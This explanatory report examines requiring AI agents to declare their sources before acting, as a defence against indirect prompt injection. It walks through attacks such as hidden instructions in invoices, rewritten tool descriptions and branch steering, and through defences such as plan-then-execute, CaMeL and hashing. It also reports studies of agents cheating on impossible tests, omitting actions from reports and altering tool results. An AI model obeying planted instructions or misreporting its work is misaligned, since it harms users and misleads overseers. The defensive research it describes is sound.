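# Requiring AI agents to declare their sources before they act

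## What it means for an agent to declare its sources

A source declaration is a list that an AI agent gives before it starts a task, naming the documents, tools and other material it will rely on. The person or company running the agent can read the list, compare it afterwards with what the agent did, or have software block anything not on it. Some existing products have similar features. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes a research mode in which a user can name the websites to search, edit the research plan before work begins, and afterwards review the sources used. According to Google's *Gemini Deep Research Agent*, developers can ask the agent for a plan and approve it before the research starts. In both products, however, a person picks the sites or tools and the agent proposes only the plan, whereas a source declaration requires the agent to list the sources itself.

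### How an agent comes to read what it reads

An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop and reading what they return. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the steps. The model receives a prompt and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model stops requesting tools.

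Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, illustrate the loop with a cooking assistant. A user asks it to find a healthy dinner recipe and order the ingredients. The assistant searches a recipe database, asks the user to choose, fetches the ingredient list, checks the pantry and orders what is missing. They write each step as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p,\ Tr_{t-1},\ M_t)$$

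where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $f$ is the model, $p$ is the user's request, $Tr_{t-1}$ is the record of earlier actions and their results, and $M_t$ is memory that persists between sessions. Everything after the bar is the context: all the text the model has before it when it produces its next output. By the time the cooking assistant places the order, its context holds the request, the recipes, the pantry list and perhaps a note from last month that the user eats no meat.

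A source is anything outside the model's weights (the numbers set during training) that supplies context. The note about meat is a source, even though nobody mentioned it today. Tool descriptions are sources too. *SPA* (2026) treats them as a separate route for attackers because they are usually in the context when the model plans.

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is a simpler way to give a model sources. Software fetches passages relevant to a question, and the model answers from them. For example, when an employee asks the company chatbot how much parental leave she can take, a search pulls the closest paragraphs from the staff handbook, and the model uses them to answer. In basic RAG, the search runs only once. An agent can choose its next search after reading the results of the last one. This freedom is useful, but it makes the agent's sources hard to list in advance, because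 nobody knows at the start exactly what it will read.

A third party may plant hostile instructions in material that an agent reads while working. This is called indirect prompt injection. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, gives the example of an email from an unknown sender whose hidden instructions direct the user's email agent to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The user in this example has asked for something harmless, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the agent needs only to refuse. *PIPETTE* (2026) explains that refusal does not work against injection because the agent has to ignore the planted text and still use the ordinary data around it.

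A user may want an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as her own to-do list. Siu and colleagues therefore say an attack occurs when the agent follows an instruction from a source with no authority to give one, and the resulting action does not serve the user's task.

### Stated, checked or enforced

In the weakest form of declaration, the agent writes a list of its sources, which a person may read, but the harness still lets the agent open anything. This requires little more than an extra instruction in the prompt, and its value depends on the model keeping to the list.

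Someone can also check the declaration afterwards against the execution log, the record of tool calls that the harness keeps and the model does not write. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built such a system for promises about actions. Before a session, the company providing the agent registers a rule, for instance that an email assistant will write only to addresses on a given list. If a user later complains, an independent verifier checks the log against the rule, and the provider pays if the agent broke the rule.

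Across three benchmarks, the system caught at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any, and in 79.8% once the researchers changed the harness to record user approvals and security-relevant actions as structured data. The system was checking a provider's promises about what an agent will do, so these percentages apply only loosely to an agent's list of what it will read. In both cases, though, an automatic check can catch only what the harness records in a form that a program can evaluate.

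In the strongest form, enforcement, the harness blocks any source that isn't on the list while the agent works. In OpenAI's site picker, a single option determines whether the list is enforced. Research stays within the sites the user added when full-web search is off, but those sites only get more weight when it is on. The Frontier Model Forum favours limits placed outside the model's reasoning because text in the context cannot override them.

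### Opened, influential and supporting sources

When people say that an agent "used" a source, they may mean that it opened the source, that the source influenced the output, or that the source supports the output. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, separate these relations by the way an investigator would establish each one:

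- The agent opened a source if the harness put it into the context. The log records this.
- A source influenced the output if the output would have differed had the source been absent or different. Finding out usually means running the step again without it.
- A source supports the output if its content gives good reason to accept the output. A reader can judge this from the two texts alone, without knowing what the agent did.

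Suppose a user asks an assistant whether the pharmacy on Mill Street opens on Sundays, and the assistant says it doesn't. Today the assistant opened the pharmacy's parking page, which doesn't mention opening hours and didn't affect the answer. The answer came from a leaflet for a different branch, which the assistant read last month and shortened in its memory to "pharmacy closed Sundays". It didn't open the leaflet today, and the leaflet isn't evidence about Mill Street. The health authority's rota does list the Mill Street branch as closed on Sundays, but the assistant never saw it. So the document the assistant opened today, the one that influenced its answer, and the one that supports the answer are three different documents.

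Strictly speaking, the leaflet influenced the agent through the memory entry, which the harness did load. Wang and colleagues count a document as a direct influence on a step only if the harness supplied it for that step.

Software can directly limit only which sources an agent opens. A harness can refuse to fetch a page, but it has no comparable control over how much weight the model gives a paragraph already in the context, and no setting changes whether one text supports another. A harness can therefore stop a page from directly influencing the agent, but it can't make the agent rely on a page it allows.

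*From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested three agents on 43 cases, making one decisive record unavailable in each. This made the agents 37.2 to 45.2 percentage points less likely to act, but they still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the completed runs. For 22 of the cases, the researchers also made a version in which the record contradicted a condition for acting, which reduced the likelihood by 54.5 to 70.0 points. The records clearly affected whether the agents acted, but an agent that had declared the missing record as its ground for acting would still have acted without it in about half of the runs.

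Asking an agent which sources it relied on also does not settle the question. Wang and colleagues rank links an agent reports itself, such as a citation it generates, as the weakest kind of provenance record, because a model can cite a passage it did not rely on (a failure of citation faithfulness).

### What the requirement is meant to achieve

One aim of declaring sources is to let a reviewer see them before the agent acts. A manager who spots last year's price list in the declaration can remove it before the agent writes forty quotations from it. For this purpose, the agent only has to state its sources, provided that somebody reads the declaration.

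Another aim is to let readers check the agent's later account of its work. Agents often finish with a summary that gives little detail. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared such reports with the logs of 5,115 sessions and found that a report referred, on average, to 9.4% of the actions in its session. This is partly because the reports are short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. Still, a reader cannot tell from four claims which files the agent skipped. A list of sources declared at the start of the task gives the reader a fixed record to compare with both the summary and the log.

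The log has to be kept where the agent cannot alter it. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR and the research organisation Redwood Research into a break-in by AI agents at the platform Hugging Face. The investigation found that agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

The third aim is security. If an agent can open only the sources it named at the outset, a page planted elsewhere on the web can't steer it, because the agent never reads that page. The declaration has to come before the reading, much as plan-then-execute designs fix the steps of a task before the agent reads any untrusted material.

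Injected text can cause harm by changing an agent's actions or by changing only their result. In control-flow hijacking, the text makes the agent take actions that were not part of the user's task. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a forum post that sends an agent to a settings page to leak the user's private data. In outcome manipulation, the planned actions stay the same but the result changes. In an example from *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026), a user wants a watch from a well-known brand, and a seller's planted text gets the agent to buy a copy from a less reputable brand. *SPA* gives a starker example, in which a false value, without any injected instruction, sends a planned bank transfer to the attacker's account.

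Piet and colleagues leave ordinary misinformation, such as flattering fake reviews, out of their threat model because it would fool a person too. For source declarations, such misinformation belongs under outcome manipulation, because a false figure in a document the reviewer approved changes the result just as an injected command does.

Researchers score defences with two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is reached. In the notation of *PIPETTE*, slightly simplified, it is

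$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Phi_{adv}(\tau'_i)$$

where $\tau'_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ attacked runs and $\Phi_{adv}$ equals 1 if the run fulfils the attacker's task and 0 otherwise. Utility is the share of runs in which the agent completes the user's task. The two belong together, because an agent that refuses every request scores zero on both.

Chow and colleagues report 77.8% utility and a 0% attack success rate for Baya, a web agent that writes its whole program before it sees the live site. A step-by-step agent that could use both the browser and the websites' programming interfaces had 66.7% utility and a 16.2% attack success rate. The two measures come from different benchmarks, so the utility figures come from tasks without attacks. *PIPETTE* also measures whether the user's task succeeds during an attack, which is a harder test.

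### The evidence is indirect

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to isolate the effect of declaring sources in advance. Such an experiment would give the same agents the same tasks with and without the requirement, and compare which sources they opened, what they got right and how often attacks succeeded.

The closest example is a coding agent that has to declare why it is acting, though not what sources it is relying on. Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, built a harness that rejects any shell command unless the model first names the type of act, from a list of seven, and gives a reason. The harness then compares the files before and after the command to check whether the effects match the declared type. The researchers gave two models programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Of 400 completed runs, 49 involved cheating, and in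 44 of those the model's declared reasons disclosed the cheat. The file comparison flagged only three runs. The agents were mostly candid when required to give a reason, but every run had this requirement, so the study cannot show whether it changed what they did.

*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) does include the missing comparison groups, one of which received a filler prompt. But the researchers prompted the agent to commit to an interpretation of the question, rather than to declare its sources. They advise against using that prompt as a general intervention because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation. A list of sources might have the same drawback if the agent writes it before understanding the task, though nobody seems to have tested this.

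The remaining evidence is of four related kinds. Studies of fixed plans, such as the one on Baya, are the closest on security, but these plans fix what the agent may do and still let it read anything on the permitted pages. Studies of tool limits bear on the part of a declaration that lists tools. *AttriGuard* (2026) points out a known weakness of such limits, which is that they do not help when the attack needs the same tools as the user's task. Citation tests examine whether a passage supports an answer or shaped it, mostly in systems where software chose the passages and the model declared nothing beforehand. Comparisons of self-reports with logs measure how much an agent's account leaves out, but the agent normally gives that account after the work, too late to be held to it.

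## Deciding what the declaration must list

An agent's context usually holds more than the documents its user has in mind. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined twelve agent products, including Claude Code and Codex, in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*. Depending on the product, the harness loaded memory files, skill descriptions, folder listings or the notes programmers attach to their changes, and vendors often did not document this. Before accepting a declaration, a reviewer needs to know who can write to each source and whether the agent could have known about it when it made the list.

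### Tracing who can write to a source

Siu and colleagues offer a notation for the question of who can write. An input $x$ is any single piece of information that enters the context, and a function $\mathcal{L}(x)$ gives the source or sources it came from. Permissions form a graph

$$G = (\mathbf{S}, \mathbf{R}), \qquad \mathbf{R} \subseteq \mathbf{S} \times \mathbf{S}$$

where $\mathbf{S}$ is the set of all sources, and a pair $(s_1, s_2)$ in $\mathbf{R}$ means that $s_1$ has permission to access or influence $s_2$. User A has such a link to her own calendar but not to user B's. The framework uses "source" more broadly than a declaration does, since it includes people and the agent itself. It also divides sources at each step into authenticated ones, such as a logged-in user, and unauthenticated ones, such as a recipe blog.

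If a reviewer keeps only the links that allow writing, a source's writers are all those with a link to it. But the reviewer has to follow the links back more than one step. In one of Siu and colleagues' examples, a malicious document states that a user, Alice, has temporary administrator rights over all databases, and the statement ends up in the agent's memory. Even if only the agent has permission to write to that memory, the document's author chose the wording of the statement.

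### The kinds of source

Other people wrote many of a user's own files, which look like the easiest sources to list because the user can name them and the harness can show the agent what is in a folder. A downloads folder consists mostly of other people's documents, and any colleague with access to a shared folder can edit what is there.

With web pages, the agent knows in advance only the addresses that the user or operator supplies, and it finds the rest by searching. The site's owner writes the page, and on many sites visitors add comments or reviews. With retrieved passages, the agent can name the collection and perhaps the query in advance, but the search software picks the passages. Anyone who can add a document to the collection could have written them. For a staff handbook, that may be two people in the personnel department, but for an archive of support emails, it is every customer.

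Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a program called a server offers tools to the agent. Each tool has a definition, which includes its name, the form its inputs must take and usually a plain-language description. The harness can request these definitions before the task starts, so the agent can list the tools, but it can't know what they will return. An email tool, for example, can return text written by anyone who knows the address. Under MCP, a tool's name need only be unique within its server, so two servers may each offer a tool called "search", and the declaration should identify the server as well.

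A tool's publisher, who may be a stranger, writes its description. In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues show that a malicious description can manipulate how an agent system plans. Their system first drafts a plan from the user's request alone, using generic tools such as "file reader" and "email sender", and then matches these to the installed apps. An agent could draw up its declaration in the same order. Descriptions can also be false. The Model Context Protocol lets a server label a tool as read-only, but the project warns in a blog post (2026) that an untrusted server can put this label on a tool that deletes files.

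An agent writes its stored memory partly from what users tell it and partly from what it reads. The harness often loads this memory at the start of a session, so the entries are easy to list. However, the list won't show who supplied the information in each entry unless the entry includes a record of its origin.

Instruction files tell an agent how to work in a particular folder, and anyone who can add a file to the folder can write one. The agent may discover these files only after it starts working. The version of Claude Code that Li, Cui and colleagues studied automatically loaded a folder's CLAUDE.md instruction file when it touched a file in that folder.

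A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference documents, for a particular kind of work. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) explains that an agent sees each skill's description at startup but loads the instructions only when it activates the skill. An agent can therefore declare a skill whose instructions it hasn't read. It may also fail to predict which skills it will use, because *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) describes the choice as probabilistic. A skill's author can list the tools the skill may use, but this does not replace a declaration. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that Claude Code applies the list while Anthropic's toolkit for building agents ignores it.

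The operator, the company that deploys the agent, writes the system prompt, which is in the context from the start, but other people's text can be placed beside it. When started in a code repository, the same version of Claude Code added the notes on the five most recent code changes at the system prompt's level of authority, so a programmer who had submitted a change could put text there too.

Messages from other agents are the hardest to trace. An agent can declare in advance which agent it will ask for help, but the reply may draw on anything the second agent has read, and the reply's writers then include everyone who wrote that material. Siu and colleagues leave open how permissions should carry over when one agent delegates to another.

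The harness loads the system prompt, memory, instruction files and tool definitions before the agent makes any choice, so it is better placed than the agent to list them. The agent can then add the documents and tools it has chosen for the task.

### Why the list leaves out the model's own knowledge

A model also draws on what it learned in training, which no declaration can itemise. Training adjusts the model's weights using a vast number of documents but leaves no record of which documents each fact came from. *NanoKnow* (2026) notes that finding where in the training data a model learned something remains an open research question.

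Even the simpler question of whether an answer came from the context or the weights is hard to settle. In an example from *Context or Knowledge* (2026), a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" whether or not the document it was given is relevant. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that nobody can tell from the output which source was used when both produce equally plausible text. Attribution methods try to trace an answer to its sources, but all those tested in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) performed near chance at telling the two apart.

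A declaration can state which facts must come from a document. For example, a lawyer may require her agent to take every filing deadline from the current court rules. She can then check the deadlines against the rules, although she can't confirm that the agent got them there.

### How precise each entry should be

An entry can name one file, a whole folder, a web domain or a rule for choosing sources. Naming one file is the most restrictive option. It suits tasks where the user already knows what the agent needs, but it fails when the agent discovers halfway through that the answer is in another file, such as an appendix saved separately.

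Listing the folder would let the agent open the appendix. It would also allow any file that someone adds after the reviewer has approved the list, along with instruction files that the harness loads automatically. Gemini CLI, another of the products Li, Cui and colleagues examined, searched the subfolders for such files at launch. Their attack on it used an instruction file placed several folders deep in a proposed code change.

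Listing a web domain can be imprecise, because one domain can cover millions of pages by different people. A government department controls most of the pages on its domain, whereas a code-sharing site hosts whatever its users upload. Before approving a domain, a reviewer should therefore ask who can publish there as well as who owns it.

For open-ended research, the agent often can't name pages in advance, and the best it can declare may be a rule such as "the first five results for this query". The rule limits how much the agent reads and stops it from following links at will. But anyone who can get a page into the top five also gets it onto the declared list, and the results may change from one day to the next. The harness should therefore save the results it received, so that a reviewer can see which pages the rule allowed.

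Tools raise the same issue. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that *ACE* examines, makes a detailed plan but keeps only its list of apps. During the task, a model chooses the next app after reading what earlier ones returned. Li, Mallick and colleagues found two attacks that work through the output of a malicious app, which shows how much an attacker can still do when the declaration lists only apps. An attacker could do much less with an entry that permits an email app only to read messages from one sender.

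Broad entries keep the agent from getting stuck, but they also make it easy to pad the list with sources it doesn't need. A sensible default is to make each entry as narrow as possible given what the agent knows at the start. One declaration can mix types of entry, such as a named contract and a rule for news searches.

### Fixing the contents as well as the address

A file name or web address gives the harness a location, but somebody can change what is stored there. Siu and colleagues describe an attacker replacing a file after an agent has checked who owns it but before the agent uses it.

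In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) found that 40.6% of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version in the public MCP registry had changed their description or destination at least once while keeping every identifier the same. Most of these had rewritten a description, which is often harmless, but 370 had moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, though a user's software cannot tell a routine move from a takeover. Half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared. The study compared published versions, so its figures are more relevant to a declaration that a company reuses for months than to one for a ten-minute task.

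A version number is the simplest remedy. If the declaration lists "staff handbook, version 12", the harness rejects version 13. This works only if the publisher changes the number whenever the contents change.

A cryptographic hash removes that reliance. It is a short code that a program computes from the contents of a file. The same contents always give the same code, and a good hash function makes it infeasible to find different contents that match. When the agent makes its declaration, the harness computes

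$$d = H(c_0)$$

from the contents $c_0$ and puts $d$ on the list. When the agent later asks for the source, the harness computes $H(c_t)$ from the contents at that moment and opens it only if $H(c_t) = d$. A single altered comma gives a different code. The harness can do all this without showing the file to the model, so it can fix the contents of an untrusted document before the agent reads a word of it.

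Hashes matter for tool definitions too. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, describes a security team that approves a server with a tool called `read_file`. Weeks later an attacker breaks into the server and rewrites the tool's description to include instructions for stealing data. A harness that checks only names finds `read_file` on the list and loads the attacker's text into the context. If the declaration also includes a hash of the approved definition, the harness can detect the change and refuse the tool. MCP has no built-in check of this kind. It lets a server announce changes to its tools, but an attacker who controls the server can omit the announcement.

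Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a similar weakness in 2025. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-54136* that it asked users to approve each MCP entry once and then trusted anything under the same name. An attacker with access to a shared project could add a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and swap in one that took control of the colleague's computer. Within two weeks of the report, Cursor's makers changed it so that any change to an entry, even an added space, required new approval. But users who have to approve every added space may stop reading the requests.

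A hash covers only the text or code that went into it, so a tool with an unchanged definition can still behave differently if its publisher alters the program behind it. Hashing the whole program with its dependencies helps, but *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) notes that a signed hash establishes where the code came from without showing how it treats data. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested 59 tools over eleven weeks and found that seven responded differently even though their versions hadn't changed. They propose recording a tool's answers to test inputs at approval and comparing them with new answers before use. In a trial with sixteen tasks, this reduced the number of tasks affected by altered tools from fifteen to nine. The comparison can't detect a tool that gives the right answer while secretly copying the data elsewhere.

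The contents of some sources, such as a bank balance or a weather forecast, are supposed to change. For these sources, a declaration can specify only the address and the tool, and the harness can save what the agent received.

### An invoice and a contract

Suppose a bakery's owner asks an agent to check her flour supplier's March invoice against their contract, and to pay it if the two match. The contract is for 500 kilos a month at 80p a kilo, so the invoice should be for £400. The agent runs without stored memory, and the harness fills in the hashes, which are shortened here.

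| Source | Version | Purpose | Who can write to it | What it may influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's request | Message as sent | Sets the task | Owner | Whether to check and pay |
| System prompt | Hash b81e… | Gives general rules | Company running the agent | What the agent may do in any task |
| contract.pdf | Hash 9f2c… | Gives the agreed quantity and price | Owner and supplier, until they signed it | The amount the agent expects |
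| invoice-march.pdf | Hash 41be… | Gives the amount due | Supplier, or someone posing as the supplier | Whether the invoice matches, and the amount to pay |
| Supplier's record in the accounts system | Revision 7 | Gives the supplier's bank account | Owner and bookkeeper | Who receives the money |
| Tools for reading files and records | Hash of each definition | Open the sources above | Company running the agent | How the agent requests a file or record |
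| Payment tool | Hash c07d… of the definition | Sends the money | Bank | How the agent fills in the payment |

The last column follows a rule from Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PROVISO*. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, but the invoice contains an instruction to pay account C. They argue that the agent may take the amount from the invoice, but that only the user can decide who gets paid. More generally, the user and the operator must authorise the action and its target, while documents the agent reads may supply the other details. Their system learns from past outcomes which actions to allow rather than applying the rule directly, so its results don't test a written table like this one.

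The harness can enforce part of the column by comparing the account number on each payment with the supplier's record before the money goes out, and blocking the payment if they differ. If a fraudster sends a convincing invoice for £400 with a new account number, any payment that goes through will reach the real supplier, and at worst the bakery will have paid a bill early or twice. The harness can't stop a sentence in the invoice from influencing the model's judgement of whether the two documents match, although a simple program could check the £400 separately.

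The list also excludes sources the agent might need. Suppose the invoice comes to £420 and refers to a letter in which the owner accepted a price rise. The letter isn't in the declaration, so the agent can't open it. Based on the sources it declared, the agent should report a mismatch and pay nothing.

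## Taking the declaration before the agent reads untrusted material

A declaration restrains an attacker only if the attacker had no influence on it. The bakery's agent could not open the letter about the price rise because it had finished its list of sources before it read the invoice. If it had written the list afterwards, the invoice could have led it to add the letter, but a fraudster's invoice could just as easily have led it to add a forged one.

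### One invoice, read in two orders

Most agents choose each step after reading the result of the last one, a pattern that Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, call ReAct. Suppose a fraudster sends the bakery an invoice in the supplier's name, with a line of white text telling the reader to consult a notice on a website before paying. An agent that declares its sources as it goes along could be caught like this:

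1. The owner asks the agent to check the March invoice and pay it if it matches the contract.
2. The agent opens the invoice, and the harness adds the text to the context, including the hidden line.
3. The agent chooses its next step from everything in the context. It decides to read the notice and adds the address to its declared sources.
4. The harness finds the address on the list and fetches the page, which gives a new bank account for the payment.

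The log matches the declaration throughout, so a later comparison finds nothing wrong. If the agent commits first, the same invoice has less effect:

1. The owner makes the same request.
2. The agent lists the contract, the invoice, the supplier's record and the payment tool. The harness stores the list where the agent can't change it.
3. The agent opens the invoice, and the hidden line enters the context.
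4. If the agent now asks for the notice, the harness finds no entry for it and refuses.

The notation for an agent's steps makes the difference precise. If the agent writes its list $D$ just before step $t$, then

$$D \sim f(\cdot \mid p,\ Tr_{t-1},\ M_t)$$

and one planted line anywhere in the record $Tr_{t-1}$ can change the list. Before the first step there is no record, so

$$D \sim f(\cdot \mid p,\ M_1,\ T)$$

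where $T$ stands for the tool descriptions, which are usually in the context from the start. Nothing that the agent reads later appears after the bar, so none of it can affect the list.

An attacker can still influence the list through $p$, $M_1$ or $T$. A user may paste text from a malicious website into her request, a memory entry may repeat a sentence from a stranger's document, and strangers write many tool descriptions. Even a folder listing is a risk if the agent sees it before committing to the list. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes in one case study that the attacker can choose file names as well as file contents.

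### Fixing the steps as well as the sources

A list of sources restricts what the agent opens, but the agent still decides what to do after reading them. A line hidden in an invoice could lead it to pay before checking the contract, or to pay twice. In a plan-then-execute design, the agent therefore also writes down its steps before it reads anything untrusted.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, John Doe. The plan has one call that reads today's calendar and another that writes an email to John's address, with the body still blank. An attacker who plants instructions in a calendar entry can't add a third call or redirect the email, because both the calls and the recipient are already fixed in the plan. But the attacker can change the body, which the assistant writes after reading the calendar.

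Del Rosario and colleagues separate the planner, which writes the steps, from the executor, which carries them out and may be a smaller model or an ordinary program. The executor gets only the tool the current step needs. In their example, it adds up costs in the first step without access to the email tool it will need in the second. They also suggest an optional verifier, a person or program that inspects the plan before any step runs. A reviewer could read the source declaration at the same point.

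Plans that fix only the tool names offer much less protection. In another of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, a file assistant commits to two ordinary commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. An injected instruction can still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. A plan that also fixed the folders would prevent this.

An agent that must follow a fixed plan can't, for example, look at the result of a database query and decide that it needs another, so fixed plans suit tasks whose steps the agent can work out from the request alone.

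### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

In the schedule example, one model may both write the plan and read the calendar. The dual-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, splits these jobs between two models. A privileged model plans and can call tools but never receives untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text and has no tools.

Suppose the privileged model has to send a message to an address that appears in an email. It calls the quarantined model to find the address, and ordinary software stores the result under a name such as `VAR`. The privileged model receives only the name. When it outputs a call to send a message to `VAR`, the software fills in the address as it makes the call. Text hidden in the email can make the quarantined model return the wrong address, but it can't give the privileged model an instruction.

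Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' code-then-execute pattern goes further by making the plan a program. The program can contain conditions and loops, so it can notify all of a user's regular collaborators even if nobody knows at the start how many there are.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal model of dual-model agents, in which an injection can't add a call to the plan. It can only make the quarantined model give a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. This can still do harm. In one example, an injection makes the quarantined model quote the user's private notes in a reply, and the plan sends that reply as intended.

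One remedy is to restrict the form of the answers. If an agent has to collect a month's invoices, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest running a separate quarantined model on each file and accepting only a yes or no on whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent treats the other files.

Planning once can also use far fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) than consulting the planner repeatedly. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compares two defences for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The one that planned once used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. The other, which sent the planner the full history at every step, used 29.6 times as many for comparable utility.

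### A false account number

An agent's control flow is the choice and order of its actions, and its data flow is the movement of values between them. Control-flow hijacking changes the former. Outcome manipulation can succeed through the latter alone, as a plan for the bakery shows:

```
contract = read_file("contract.pdf")
invoice  = read_file("invoice-march.pdf")
agreed   = extract("quantity times price", contract)
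due      = extract("amount due", invoice)
account  = extract("bank account", invoice)
if due == agreed:
    pay(account, due)
```

Here `extract` passes a document to the quarantined model, which returns a single value. If the fraudster's invoice is for £400 and gives their account, every line runs as planned, and the agent pays the fraudster £400 without opening an undeclared source or taking an extra step.

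The attack fails if the fifth line takes the account from the supplier's record instead:

```
account  = read_record("flour supplier").account
```

The payment no longer uses the number on the invoice. A list that only named the contract, the invoice and the supplier's record would permit both versions of the plan. The table's column on what each source may influence rules out the first version, because it allows only the supplier's record to determine who receives the money.

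A fraudster who knows the contract can also exploit the condition in the plan, making the two amounts match and so choosing whether the agent pays. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, using false data to send an agent down a harmful branch of its own plan. Across 74 attack configurations, the attacks succeeded almost as often against an agent that planned first (87.8%) as against a step-by-step agent (90.5%).

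The same researchers built COBRA, a system that attaches limits to each branch before the agent reads anything. These limits can restrict which sites the agent contacts, which tools it uses and which values it sends. COBRA stopped every attack in their benchmark and kept 97% of utility on tasks without attacks. However, they designed the benchmark around the attack that COBRA addresses, and the limits don't establish whether a condition is true.

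### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines two models with automatic checks on data flow. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One of them, the privileged model, writes a program in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request and other trusted input. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy, a short function that allows or refuses the call based on the tool, its arguments and their labels.

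With a suitable policy, CaMeL would catch the first version of the bakery's plan. The interpreter would label the account number as coming from the invoice, and the policy would block payments to an account number with that label. The same policy could allow an amount from the invoice, because it can treat each argument separately. But someone has to write a correct policy for each sensitive tool.

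*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the interpreter so that values also keep their origin labels when one agent passes them to another. The sending agent has to pass the values separately from its message, so that text from a tool can't enter the receiving agent's instructions.

Labels that follow only the data can miss information revealed by which branch a plan takes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a plan that branches on the quarantined model's answer. An injection makes the answer 1 exactly when a private note is 1, so the branch reveals whether the note is 1, even though the plan never sends the note itself.

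CaMeL also lets its planner try again after an error, which weakens the separation between planning and reading. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out that error messages can depend on data from the failed attempt. CaMeL censors these messages, but without a formal guarantee that none of that data gets through. Their own agent, Randori, avoids the problem by first testing its program in a simulated world with trusted data. It runs the program on real data only after judging it satisfactory.

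CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, instead checks the program before any tool runs. It translates the program into a model of all its possible paths and tests each path against rules such as "never pay an untrusted recipient". If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of that path and can repair the program. Since no tool has run, the description contains nothing from an untrusted document.

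### Planning around stored items

*SPA* addresses a problem that arises when an agent keeps results between requests. For example, a user asks the agent on Monday to retrieve an invoice from Acme and keep the details, and on Tuesday asks it to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". The planner has to know that the stored invoice exists, but if it reads the invoice, text an attacker planted in it can influence the payment plan.

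SPA therefore shows the planner only metadata about each stored item: its format, the request that produced it, and notes on its purpose and meaning. An earlier planner wrote those notes without seeing the contents. The planner uses the new request, the metadata and the tool catalogue to write a complete plan with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored item, call a tool, consult the quarantined model, display something to the user, branch on a condition, or repeat steps in a loop. A checker then examines the whole plan. If any check fails, SPA ends the request without asking for another plan.

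The checker gives each value a confidentiality level $c$ and an integrity level $i$, which measures how far the system trusts it. A value made from two others, $a$ and $b$, gets the levels

$$c_{ab} = c_a \sqcup c_b \qquad \text{and} \qquad i_{ab} = i_a \sqcap i_b$$

When the levels form a simple scale, this means that the result is as confidential as the more confidential input and only as trustworthy as the less trustworthy one. A summary of an untrusted email is therefore untrusted too. The checker permits a call to tool $f$ only if

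$$C(\lambda) \sqsubseteq_C C_{\text{in}}(f) \quad \text{and} \quad I_{\text{in}}(f) \sqsubseteq_I I(\lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ combines the labels of all the arguments and of any condition that led to the call. The inputs must be no more confidential than the tool may receive, and at least as trustworthy as it requires.

This rule can block legitimate work. If the bakery's payment tool requires trusted inputs, SPA rejects even the safer version of the plan. The account comes from the supplier's record, but the amount comes from the invoice, as does one of the two values compared to decide whether to pay. *SPA* suggests setting separate requirements for each argument as a possible improvement. That would let the amount come from the invoice, but the checker would also need a way to accept a condition that depends on the invoice.

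Metadata alone seems to be enough for finding stored items. The researchers split 97 benchmark tasks into sequences of two to five requests. When an earlier request had stored what a later one needed, the later plan retrieved it 95.4% of the time without the flow checks and 89.9% with them. This suggests that an agent can often declare a stored source correctly without reading it.

### What planning and checking each contribute

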